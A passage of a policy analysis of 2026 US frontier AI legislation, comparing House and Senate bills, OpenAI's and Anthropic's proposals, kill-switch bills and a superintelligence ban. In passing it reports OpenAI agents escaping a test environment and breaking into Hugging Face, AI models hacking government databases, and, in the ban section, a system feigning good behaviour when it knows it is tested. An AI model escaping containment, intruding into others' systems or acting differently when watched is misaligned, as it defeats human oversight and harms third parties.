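Obernolte, Trahan's Republican partner, had not formally joined the revised version, though she said they were still talking. His absence is unsurprising, since he had wanted preemption from the negotiations. The revision also removed developers' main reason to support the bill. The July version would have replaced several sets of state rules with one federal set, while the revision would add the federal rules to the state ones.

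### The SAFE AI Act

Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of a rival bill on the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, promised safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, and a right for states to go further. Maloy stressed that Utah could set its own safeguards. Her support shows that some Republicans dislike preemption for the same reasons that 17 Republican governors did in 2025.

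The full discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues judged it the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, much as in Trahan's October draft.

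Under the FRONTIER Act, Heron's developer can release the model in April and hear about the bad screening in September. Under the SAFE AI Act, a government tester would look for the problem, and the developer would have to meet the standard, before anyone used the model. This is close to licensing, although the Secretary would block dangerous models instead of approving safe ones.

The draft also addresses the speed of AI development, which no earlier bill had done directly. CAISI could require a company to set and keep limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. The concern is that such research could move too quickly for anyone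 to test the results. A limit on abilities would be hard to enforce because developers often can't predict what a training run will produce. A limit on computing power or other inputs would be easier to check.

| | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Revised FRONTIER Act, November | SAFE AI Act, December draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Both parties | Both parties | Trahan, without Obernolte | Both parties |
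| Regulator | CAISI, outside the standards institute | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | New Commerce office | Commerce Department, including CAISI |
| Who evaluates | Licensed evaluators | Licensed evaluators | Licensed evaluators | Government staff inside companies |
| If safeguards are inadequate | No clear consequence | Emergency order if the risk is imminent | Corrective order | Secretary can block release |
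| State laws | No enforcement of laws on AI development for three years | National standard for transparency, audits and reporting | Stricter laws allowed | Stricter laws allowed |

Hashim and colleagues thought the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem was delay. The Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, so a law passed in January 2027 would not take full effect until July 2028. Some delay is unavoidable, because the government would have to write standards and hire people who can test frontier models, and it has few of them now. The executive branch has kept improvising, as Bullock warned it would. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

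## Proposals drafted by AI companies, 2026

The Center for AI Policy had to offer its bill text to one congressional office after another, but by 2026 some offices were asking Anthropic for text. Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for federal law in June, within a week of the first Obernolte-Trahan draft. An office that wanted industry support for a bill could now start from a developer's version instead of a safety group's.

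### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts for the whole country rules that the states have already tested. The federal law would start from the requirements of California, New York and Illinois, including safety frameworks, incident reports and annual audits. It would also protect employees who report severe risks even when nobody has broken a law, a protection the Obernolte-Trahan draft lacked. Congress would then preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" and leave subjects such as youth protection and electricity to the states.

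OpenAI also wanted a permanent, better-funded CAISI with access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The lack of a power to block releases was a clear retreat from 2023, when Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences.

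OpenAI's proposed rule that companies report incidents "involving deployed models" also left a gap. Seven weeks later, the company's agents escaped from a test environment. If the model behind them had not yet been deployed, the rule might not have required OpenAI to report the escape.

The most careful criticism came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, which published an annotated copy of the blueprint. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, asked what the government would have to build before each provision could work. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of better AI). The blueprint leaves "severe risk" undefined, and few auditors are qualified. Definitions alone can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials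 had still not settled what counts as an incident.

Congress can preempt state laws with a single sentence in a statute. Khan's main worry was that it would do so at once and leave the country with neither state rules nor a working federal system. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", but that could mean either enacted or running. Congress could remove the doubt by keeping state laws in force until the first federal evaluations are under way.

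Khan also objected to granting automatic permission when CAISI missed the deadline, because the requirement would weaken as CAISI got busier. If CAISI had 60 days for each evaluation and enough staff for two at a time, it could finish about 12 a year. If five developers each released four models a year that needed evaluation, about eight would be released untested. Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead. With only about five frontier developers, government staff could also do the assessments themselves, which might be quicker than building a private industry to do them.

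A less obvious problem is that developers would help design the tests, which gives them some say in when the law applies to them. CAISI would write the methods for measuring dangers, but with the developers' help and using measurements they supply. Some of this is unavoidable because most of the experts work for the companies.

### Anthropic's June framework

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a stricter one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency had been the right goal while the risks were still vague, but that Mythos had shown they were real. He now wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could be officials or private organisations that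 the government authorised and inspected. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thought state laws should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as this framework. The company's stated position was closer to the Center for AI Policy's than to OpenAI's.

### The leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

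Even then, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Hashim added that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public.

Independent evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a licence, and could certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. The draft would preempt state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but not child safety or civil rights laws.

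Anthropic's October bill differed from its June framework on two central points, though Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes the company as saying the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework. The framework had the government authorise and inspect private evaluators, whereas the bill let them vouch for themselves. The bill also required a risk to be imminent before a model could be blocked, while under the framework an unacceptable risk was enough.

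### A serious danger that is not imminent

Suppose an evaluator finds that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, can guide a trained biologist through most of the work of making a deadly virus. A determined group would still need about a year in a laboratory, and the evaluator knows of nobody who is trying.

Such a virus could kill thousands, so the finding meets the casualty threshold in Anthropic's draft, but it does not meet the imminence test, so the evaluator has no 72-hour duty to warn Commerce. If Commerce hears of the finding anyway, it has to build its own case, and a judge who must weigh the disruption to Heron's users would probably refuse an order. Commerce could wait for evidence that a group was close to succeeding, but by then the group might already have the instructions it needed, and blocking Heron would achieve little.

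| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| When the government hears | No 72-hour report, because the risk is not imminent | When the company does |
| Who could stop Heron | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The Commerce Secretary |
| What they would need | Proof of a foreseeable and imminent risk above the thresholds | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk, with at least a preliminary basis |
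| Who has to go to court | Commerce, before Heron comes off the market | The developer, after the order takes effect |

The July FRONTIER Act might not stop Heron either, because a court could well decide that a danger a year away is not imminent. But officials would at least know about the problem, and Trahan's November revision would let them order a correction even if the danger were not imminent.

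### What the critics said

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on the market. He also thought the draft would probably make restricting a frontier model harder for a court, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk. It is unclear how readily a court would restrict a model under existing law, but the draft would remove some of the options for doing so.

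Bullock objected to the evaluators. He expected that, without licences or standards, they would compete to be undemanding, as he had predicted evaluators would in Illinois, and that the ban on result-based fees would not prevent this.

Hashim thought the draft was indefensibly rigid. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules, even though Anthropic itself expects AI to advance very quickly. He thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. These additions were useful, since the accident at OpenAI in July was a containment failure, and other drafters could adopt them without the rest of the draft.

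Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought Anthropic wrote such a bill to protect itself from the government. It had reason to, since the Fable order had forced it to cut off all its users in June, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that it was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, took the danger of abuse seriously but wanted to reverse the bill's order, so that officials take the model down first and the company then gets a quick hearing. This seems the better answer to both worries, because an order that lapsed after a few days unless a judge confirmed it would limit a vindictive official without leaving a dangerous model on the market during the dispute.

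### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that weekend. He said the draft put the June framework into bill form for a few offices that had wanted to see it that way, and that it did not include everything the company would like in law.

He conceded the most on preemption. He wrote that Anthropic believed any preemption should be narrow and would revise the text to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz called this better than defending the original text but still unacceptable, because the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic said should be a condition of preemption.

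On blocking models, Cimino said courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so strict that nobody ever used the power. He compared this power to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that under the workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that those hazards are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. Cimino also said that export controls and other national security powers would remain. This seems to conflict with the reported ban on any other agency suspending a model, unless the draft does not count an export restriction like the Fable order as a suspension.

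Cimino defended the thresholds by pointing out that they came from California law. But California uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose, while Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could intervene. A threshold that is reasonable for planning and disclosure may be far too high for intervention. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to revisit them.

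Amodei gave a different account on 7 December, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation but that the company now had to be judged by its actions. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, gives the fullest report of his reply. Amodei said the text was not even a first draft of a bill. He took responsibility for two mistakes. The team had packaged the language to look like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. He said he had not read the text because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, and that for a real attempt he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) likewise reported that the team had gone beyond its task.

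This may well be true, but it fits poorly with the company's statement in October that the bill represented its proposals. It would also have done little to reassure an office that received the text in confidence and could not have known that Anthropic's chief executive had never read it.

### Does company support make a law possible or limit it?

Amodei's reply also made the case for company involvement. He said he had believed in 2024 that Newsom would almost certainly veto California's SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral. So he sketched several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and called the governor. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, but California later passed SB 53 with Anthropic's endorsement. Amodei also believed the company had played a key part in the Illinois law,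 the strictest of the three. Anthropic was also pushing for stronger bills in five other states.

The opposing argument is that companies support only what they can easily accept. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Such a law can still stop companies from abandoning those practices under commercial pressure, but it requires little more of a careful developer. Anthropic's SB 1047 letter is stronger evidence. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, the company asked legislators to prefer "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", and so to punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of deciding what they should do to prevent them. Like the AI LEAD Act, that approach is weak when the damage is more than the company could pay.

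Anthropic sometimes supports stricter rules than other companies do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that the company split from other technology companies over a state proposal to require independent evaluations every four months. By December, Amodei wanted more from Congress than his company's draft had proposed. His latest essay called for a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI, and for a federal floor instead of a ceiling, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that his proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic, which suggests that one company's support does little to advance a bill. The AI Safety Institute bill of 2024 failed even with support from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

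The risk that a company's draft will limit what Congress passes is probably greatest when the draft is weaker than a bill already before Congress. If even the developer best known for safety seems content with less than the FRONTIER Act, an undecided member has an easy excuse to support less too. Mowshowitz worried for this reason that the draft would act as an "anchor".

Outsiders routinely give Congress draft text. Safety groups do it too, sometimes in confidence, and the Center for AI Policy would not name the three offices that accepted its edits. Some people who read Amodei's December statement nevertheless asked why a company's chief executive was drafting American law at all. Secrecy is a bigger problem when the text comes from a developer, because the developer is writing rules for itself. OpenAI published its blueprint, and Khan had gone through it line by line within 16 days. Critics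 could examine Anthropic's draft only because somebody leaked it, and Anthropic promised to narrow the preemption clause only after they had examined it.

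## The Senate from September 2026 and the change of majority

When Anthropic's draft leaked in October 2026, the Senate had been trying and failing for more than a month to agree on its own frontier AI law. Pressure had built over the summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) noted that AI researchers had resigned over safety concerns, and a warning from one who was leaving Anthropic jolted lawmakers in early September, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026). By late September, Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) described news of AI models hacking into government databases as increasingly common.

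The House was about to leave for the election campaign. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, but that Johnson did not want to act quickly. The Senate was then the only chamber that might still act.

### The Thune-Klobuchar draft

John Thune, by now the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar had sponsored the 2023 bill on "critical-impact" AI. In 2026 they negotiated a new one with Ted Cruz. In theory, it had a better path through the Senate than any earlier frontier AI bill, because Cruz could give it a markup and Thune could give it floor time. On 10 September Gold reported that the senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split over how far the bill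 should go.

The negotiators published no text, and most of what outsiders know comes from Reuters. Stan explained that the sources for its first report were two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them. The reported terms are therefore better read as options under discussion than as settled clauses.

Developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care and would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were also debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would improve on an ordinary duty of care, because courts normally ask whether a company was careful only after somebody has been hurt, whereas Commerce could ask beforehand.

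The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. For example, Commerce might ask Heron's developer how it stops the model from helping someone make a virus. If officials saw the developer's test results and thought the safeguards were weak, they could block Heron, and the developer would probably sue. The reported terms don't specify whether Heron would stay off the market during the case, or what officials could do if the developer used the model only internally.

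The draft would override state AI laws, though how many is unclear. Cruz wrote on X that the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the federal duty covered only those threats, but the preemption clause covered every state rule on frontier models, the states would lose their rules on cyberattacks and loss of control without a federal replacement.

The negotiators mainly disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks. In its June blueprint, OpenAI had asked for preemption and government testing but not for a power to block releases, so its support for the talks doesn't mean it supported every term.

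### What the coalition asked for

On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader. The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the children's media group Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed too. Five individuals also signed, including Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act.

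No AI company signed. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all put their names to the October 2024 letter, but that one asked for a testing body with no power over them. In the text that ARI (2026) published, the signatories set out three demands as "the minimum threshold" for a federal framework:

- The government, and not AI companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should have to assess advanced models and how companies develop them.
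- Federal law should be a strong floor, with states free to add their own rules.

The draft partly met the first demand. A duty of care is binding, but it requires a developer to act reasonably without specifying what that involves. The developer decides first, Commerce may question the decision, and a court may make the final ruling. If the court looks mainly at what other frontier companies do, the industry will in effect set the standard, which the signatories wanted to prevent. Defenders of a general duty usually argue that detailed rules for this year's models will be out of date next year. Congress could address both problems by keeping the duty and letting Commerce issue specific standards under it.

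The argument about testing would determine whether the draft met the second demand. The government tests Klobuchar wanted would be independent of the companies, so they might have satisfied the signatories if developers could not refuse testing. But the signatories complained in their letter that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A testing power that starts at release would not have covered the July accident, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test.

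The two were opposed on state laws. The letter warns Congress not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal standards, and asks it to preserve the states' right to go further. The warning alone would leave room to trade state laws for stronger federal standards, but the request rules out even the narrow trade that, in July, Charlie Bullock had thought most of the AI safety community could tolerate. The summer's incidents may have hardened the groups' position, or the groups may have been asking for more than they expected to get.

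The letter doesn't ask for licensing, and it lists whistleblower protection among measures that deserve attention but are not part of the minimum.

### Kennedy's kill switch

John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had asked witnesses for concrete reforms in 2023, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broad bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably in the lame-duck session as well. He planned to ask for unanimous consent on 16 September for a bill that required AI systems to have a kill switch controlled by the companies, not the government. He wasn't sure whether anyone would object.

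Leaving the off switch with the companies avoided the dispute over federal power but made the bill fairly weak, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn them off. A legal requirement could still be useful if it made companies plan for agents that had got into other people's computers and test the plan. But the company would have to notice the problem and be willing to act. Ted Lieu's House bill would instead let a cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

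Senior Republicans supported the idea. In October, Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", as Hashim and Irwin reported. No such bill became law that autumn. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) still listed kill switches among the subjects of pending bills.

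### Warner's Safety Board bill

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, used the same procedure on 29 September for a much more demanding bill.

He had introduced an earlier version in July. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and define a frontier model as one that performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. This definition would cover an efficient model that falls below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, and an open model that becomes dangerous after retraining. But a developer might not know whether the law applied until somebody had tested the model. The main duty, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would be to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before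 release. Developers that failed to do so would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

The September bill would put an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and let it set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

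Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible", which was true of its scope, since he had left out the workforce and liability for AI agents. But it was stricter for frontier developers in at least one respect, as it more than doubled the time for testing. If Heron's developer wanted to release the model on 15 April, the board would need access by 1 March. Roll Call's account includes no power to refuse a release, though the board could presumably stop one by enforcing a standard that the model had failed. The ordinary deadline for incident reports was oddly generous, twice as long as California's.

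The bill met the coalition's first demand much better than the Thune-Klobuchar draft did, because a government body would write the standards. It apparently also left state laws alone, since Cruz complained about them.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, co-sponsored the bill. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, spoke for it and cited safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed in the previous weeks. Cruz then objected, and his objection was enough to stop the bill.

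He objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also argued that federal standards had to address the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, and that America was in an economic and ideological race with China. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on a bill with Thune and Klobuchar. He added that Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

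The complaint about haste is partly fair. Warner's bill had no number yet, and no committee had examined it. But Cruz ran the committee that would normally have examined it, and he had cancelled an AI markup planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. His own talks were at least as closed, since nobody outside them had seen a text.

Cruz's point about authority is more interesting, because a board that writes the rules, tests the models and enforces the results could misuse its power. The June order against Fable 5 had shown how abruptly the executive branch could act. Cruz didn't make clear whether he meant federal judges or outside assessors. If he meant that a court should approve an order before it takes effect, his position was close to the clause in Anthropic's draft that drew heavy criticism a few weeks later. If he meant a quick review afterwards,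 he and Warner might have been close to agreement.

Warner almost certainly did not expect the bill to pass. Senators often make requests like this to force an opponent to object in public, and this one succeeded in making Cruz say what he wanted. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner would keep trying. Two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, had meanwhile passed the Senate.

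Early on 29 September, before Warner made his request, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Thune-Klobuchar talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

### The voluntary accord

Also on 29 September, President Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the leading AI and technology companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Later that day the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Trump and the executives.

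The document says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and then lists specific steps. Johnson, who was at the lunch, described it as a statement of principles with "robust internal controls" and several layers of internal and external review. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

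The accord gives Commerce no power to demand proof and creates no duty of care. It is closer to the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which Richard Blumenthal had called unspecific and unenforceable. A company that broke its word might face a claim that it had deceived the public, but it would not violate any new safety law. The outside reviews could still find problems, and the companies did at least accept that outsiders should examine their work. Several AI companies were preparing to go public, and earlier that day Schatz had asked on the Senate floor whether anyone trusted them to regulate themselves when doing so might lower their share price.

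The signatories accepted that Congress or regulators might eventually have reason to make the steps binding, a concession that supporters of legislation could cite later. In the short run, the accord probably made delay easier, because Johnson could point to it while promising only that Congress would "further deliberate".

Some Republicans were dissatisfied with this. Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep the 2025 moratorium, called the meeting a start and suggested some form of certification. Josh Hawley published an article that day supporting mandatory testing before deployment, which his stalled bill with Blumenthal was meant to introduce.

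### Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a legislative framework in early October. It calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. This covers most of what the coalition had asked for on evaluation, and "constant" suggests that oversight would continue after a model went on sale.

The framework does not mention preemption. When a federal law does not address it, state laws usually survive unless they conflict with the federal law or Congress has clearly taken over the whole field, so a bill based on the framework would probably set a minimum that states could exceed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, said there would be no compromise unless Cantwell got serious about preempting state rules on frontier models. He may be right about the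 votes, since a bill needs 60 senators and Cruz had made the same demand. But Cantwell had little reason to offer preemption in October, because her party was likely to gain seats within weeks and she would lose a concession she could use in a later negotiation.

Hashim and Irwin reported that Democrats had another reason to publish their own plans. They feared that Republicans would use the lame-duck session to push through a bill of their choosing, perhaps Thune and Klobuchar's or the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The fear was a little exaggerated in the case of the Senate, where Republicans had 53 seats and would have needed seven Democratic votes to end a filibuster. But it was possible that they could find seven for the bill Klobuchar had co-authored.

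### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Hashim and Irwin called their position radical but said it was gaining traction.

Campaigners had been calling for a ban well before the bill. ControlAI had been telling congressional offices since 2025 that only a ban would prevent human extinction. In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it.

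The case for a ban starts from the limits of testing. An evaluator can check whether a model knows how to make a pathogen, but nobody has a reliable way to check whether a system much more capable than its testers will stay under control. Such a system might behave well because it recognised that it was being tested. If that is right, the audits and standards in the other bills would fail for the systems where they mattered most, and the safe course is not to build those systems. A ban would also leave existing models on the market for hospitals and businesses to use. Sanders went further, declaring AI a national emergency and also calling for a pause on advanced AI, according to Newsweek.

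Opponents mostly argue that a pause would stunt innovation and give China the lead. The argument is stronger against a general pause than against a ban on superintelligence, because an uncontrollable system would endanger Americans even if an American company built it first. It still has force against a ban that applies only in the United States. Such a ban would stop American companies but not Chinese ones, so it would delay superintelligence only until China caught up.

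Amodei took a middle position. He said he would be open to a pause if it was verifiable and "truly global", including China, but thought this unlikely. Instead he wanted democracies to regulate the pace of development while export controls on chips, better security at laboratories and a crackdown on copying American models slowed China down. His plan is more detailed than a plain ban, though it suits Anthropic commercially, since several of the measures would also hold back its competitors.

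Some objections are practical. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for the federal government to order an industry-wide pause. Congress could create one, but it would have to define superintelligence in terms an official could apply before the system existed. A ban on a level of ability would also be as hard to enforce as the SAFE AI Act's limits on abilities, so the law would probably have to limit computing power or forbid certain kinds of automated AI research. Such a law would resemble a strict version of that act more than a ban on a future machine.

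### The November election

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November. Representative Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that voters had backed rules for AI. She cited exit polls and more than 40 local measures on data centres in ten states, in which voters chose limits in all but one.

This is good evidence that AI mattered in the election, but much weaker evidence that frontier safety did. Data centres raise electricity bills and take up land, and a voter can object to one without having thought about risks such as biological weapons. Schumer, the expected majority leader, said two days after the vote that protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres would be among his priorities, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims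 Journal. Polls give safety groups somewhat better support. In October most voters told Reuters that Congress and the administration were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. Newsweek cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent wanted safety guardrails, but these were not defined in the question, so almost anyone could agree to them.

For frontier bills, the most important change is in who chairs the committees. Cantwell is in line to take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz, so a frontier bill could get the markup that Cruz cancelled. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, was seeking the chair of the House Science Committee. In October she and other senior House Democrats had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI had done things its designers did not intend. As members of the minority, they could not compel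 answers, but from January Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Casar has said AI executives should testify under oath.

The Democrats' plans include independent testing of advanced models and clearer liability for AI companies. Trahan's office said she would work on both. In her 1 December essay, she described the transparency rules in the July FRONTIER Act as the best she could have hoped for in a Republican Congress, but now merely "table stakes". She wants the revised bill to make developers report near misses as well as incidents.

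The Democrats still lack the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill they pass. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, still thought the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". He suggested that Democrats could put AI rules into a must-pass bill, or that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. The must-pass route looks more promising than in 2024 or 2025, because the party that wants the rules will now lead the committees that write these bills. But senators can still filibuster such a bill, and the president can veto it.

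### A special committee and a new caucus

Frontier AI bills tend not to fit clearly within one committee's jurisdiction. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and the Grassley whistleblower bill went to a committee that its sponsor didn't chair. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a single committee on AI safety with members from both parties and both chambers. Her model was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946.

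That committee had nine members from each chamber and was unusually powerful because it could send bills to the floor, which most joint committees cannot do. Its members and staff also had time to learn a difficult and partly secret subject, which is a good argument for copying it. The argument against copying it is that it became too close to the industry it oversaw. Critics accused it of promoting nuclear power at the expense of safety, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

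A new AI committee would also take work away from existing committees, just as Democrats such as Cantwell and Lofgren hoped to lead them. They could accept a select committee that only held hearings and made recommendations, but it couldn't mark up bills, so its proposals would go back to the same chairs. Setting it up might also take several months that Commerce could use to write a law. A committee that could mark up bills would be more useful but is much less likely.

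In the House, Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia joined Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas to launch the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek described it as the first congressional caucus specifically on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. As an informal group, a caucus can't advance a bill, but it gives safety groups a list of members to approach, including Republicans. Two of its founders had already worked across party lines. Beyer was a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act outline, and The Framework (2026), a newsletter, noted in July that Moran had introduced the House kill-switch bill with Lieu. Whitesides rejected what he called a false choice between doing nothing and banning AI. His position seems to leave out Sanders and Casar, though members can belong to the caucus and still support a ban on superintelligence.

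### Where the measures stood in early December

| Measure | Latest known position | What it needs in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Thune-Klobuchar draft | Talks stalled in late September, still far from a deal in October | An agreed text |
| Kennedy's kill-switch bill | Not law | Reintroduction |
| Warner's Safety Board bill | Blocked on 29 September | Reintroduction and a markup |
| Joint Commitment | Voluntary, with no statute behind it | Nothing, unless Congress turns it into law |
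| Cantwell's framework | An outline | Bill text and Republican votes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not law | Reintroduction |
| Slotkin's joint committee | A proposal | Approval by both chambers |

The bills meant to replace the companies' own promises will lapse on 3 January 2027, but the accord containing those promises will not. The government's main testing office also still depends on the administration, because Congress has not yet written it into law under any of its names. Trahan called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in a December essay, its third name in two years.

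## Why no comprehensive law has passed

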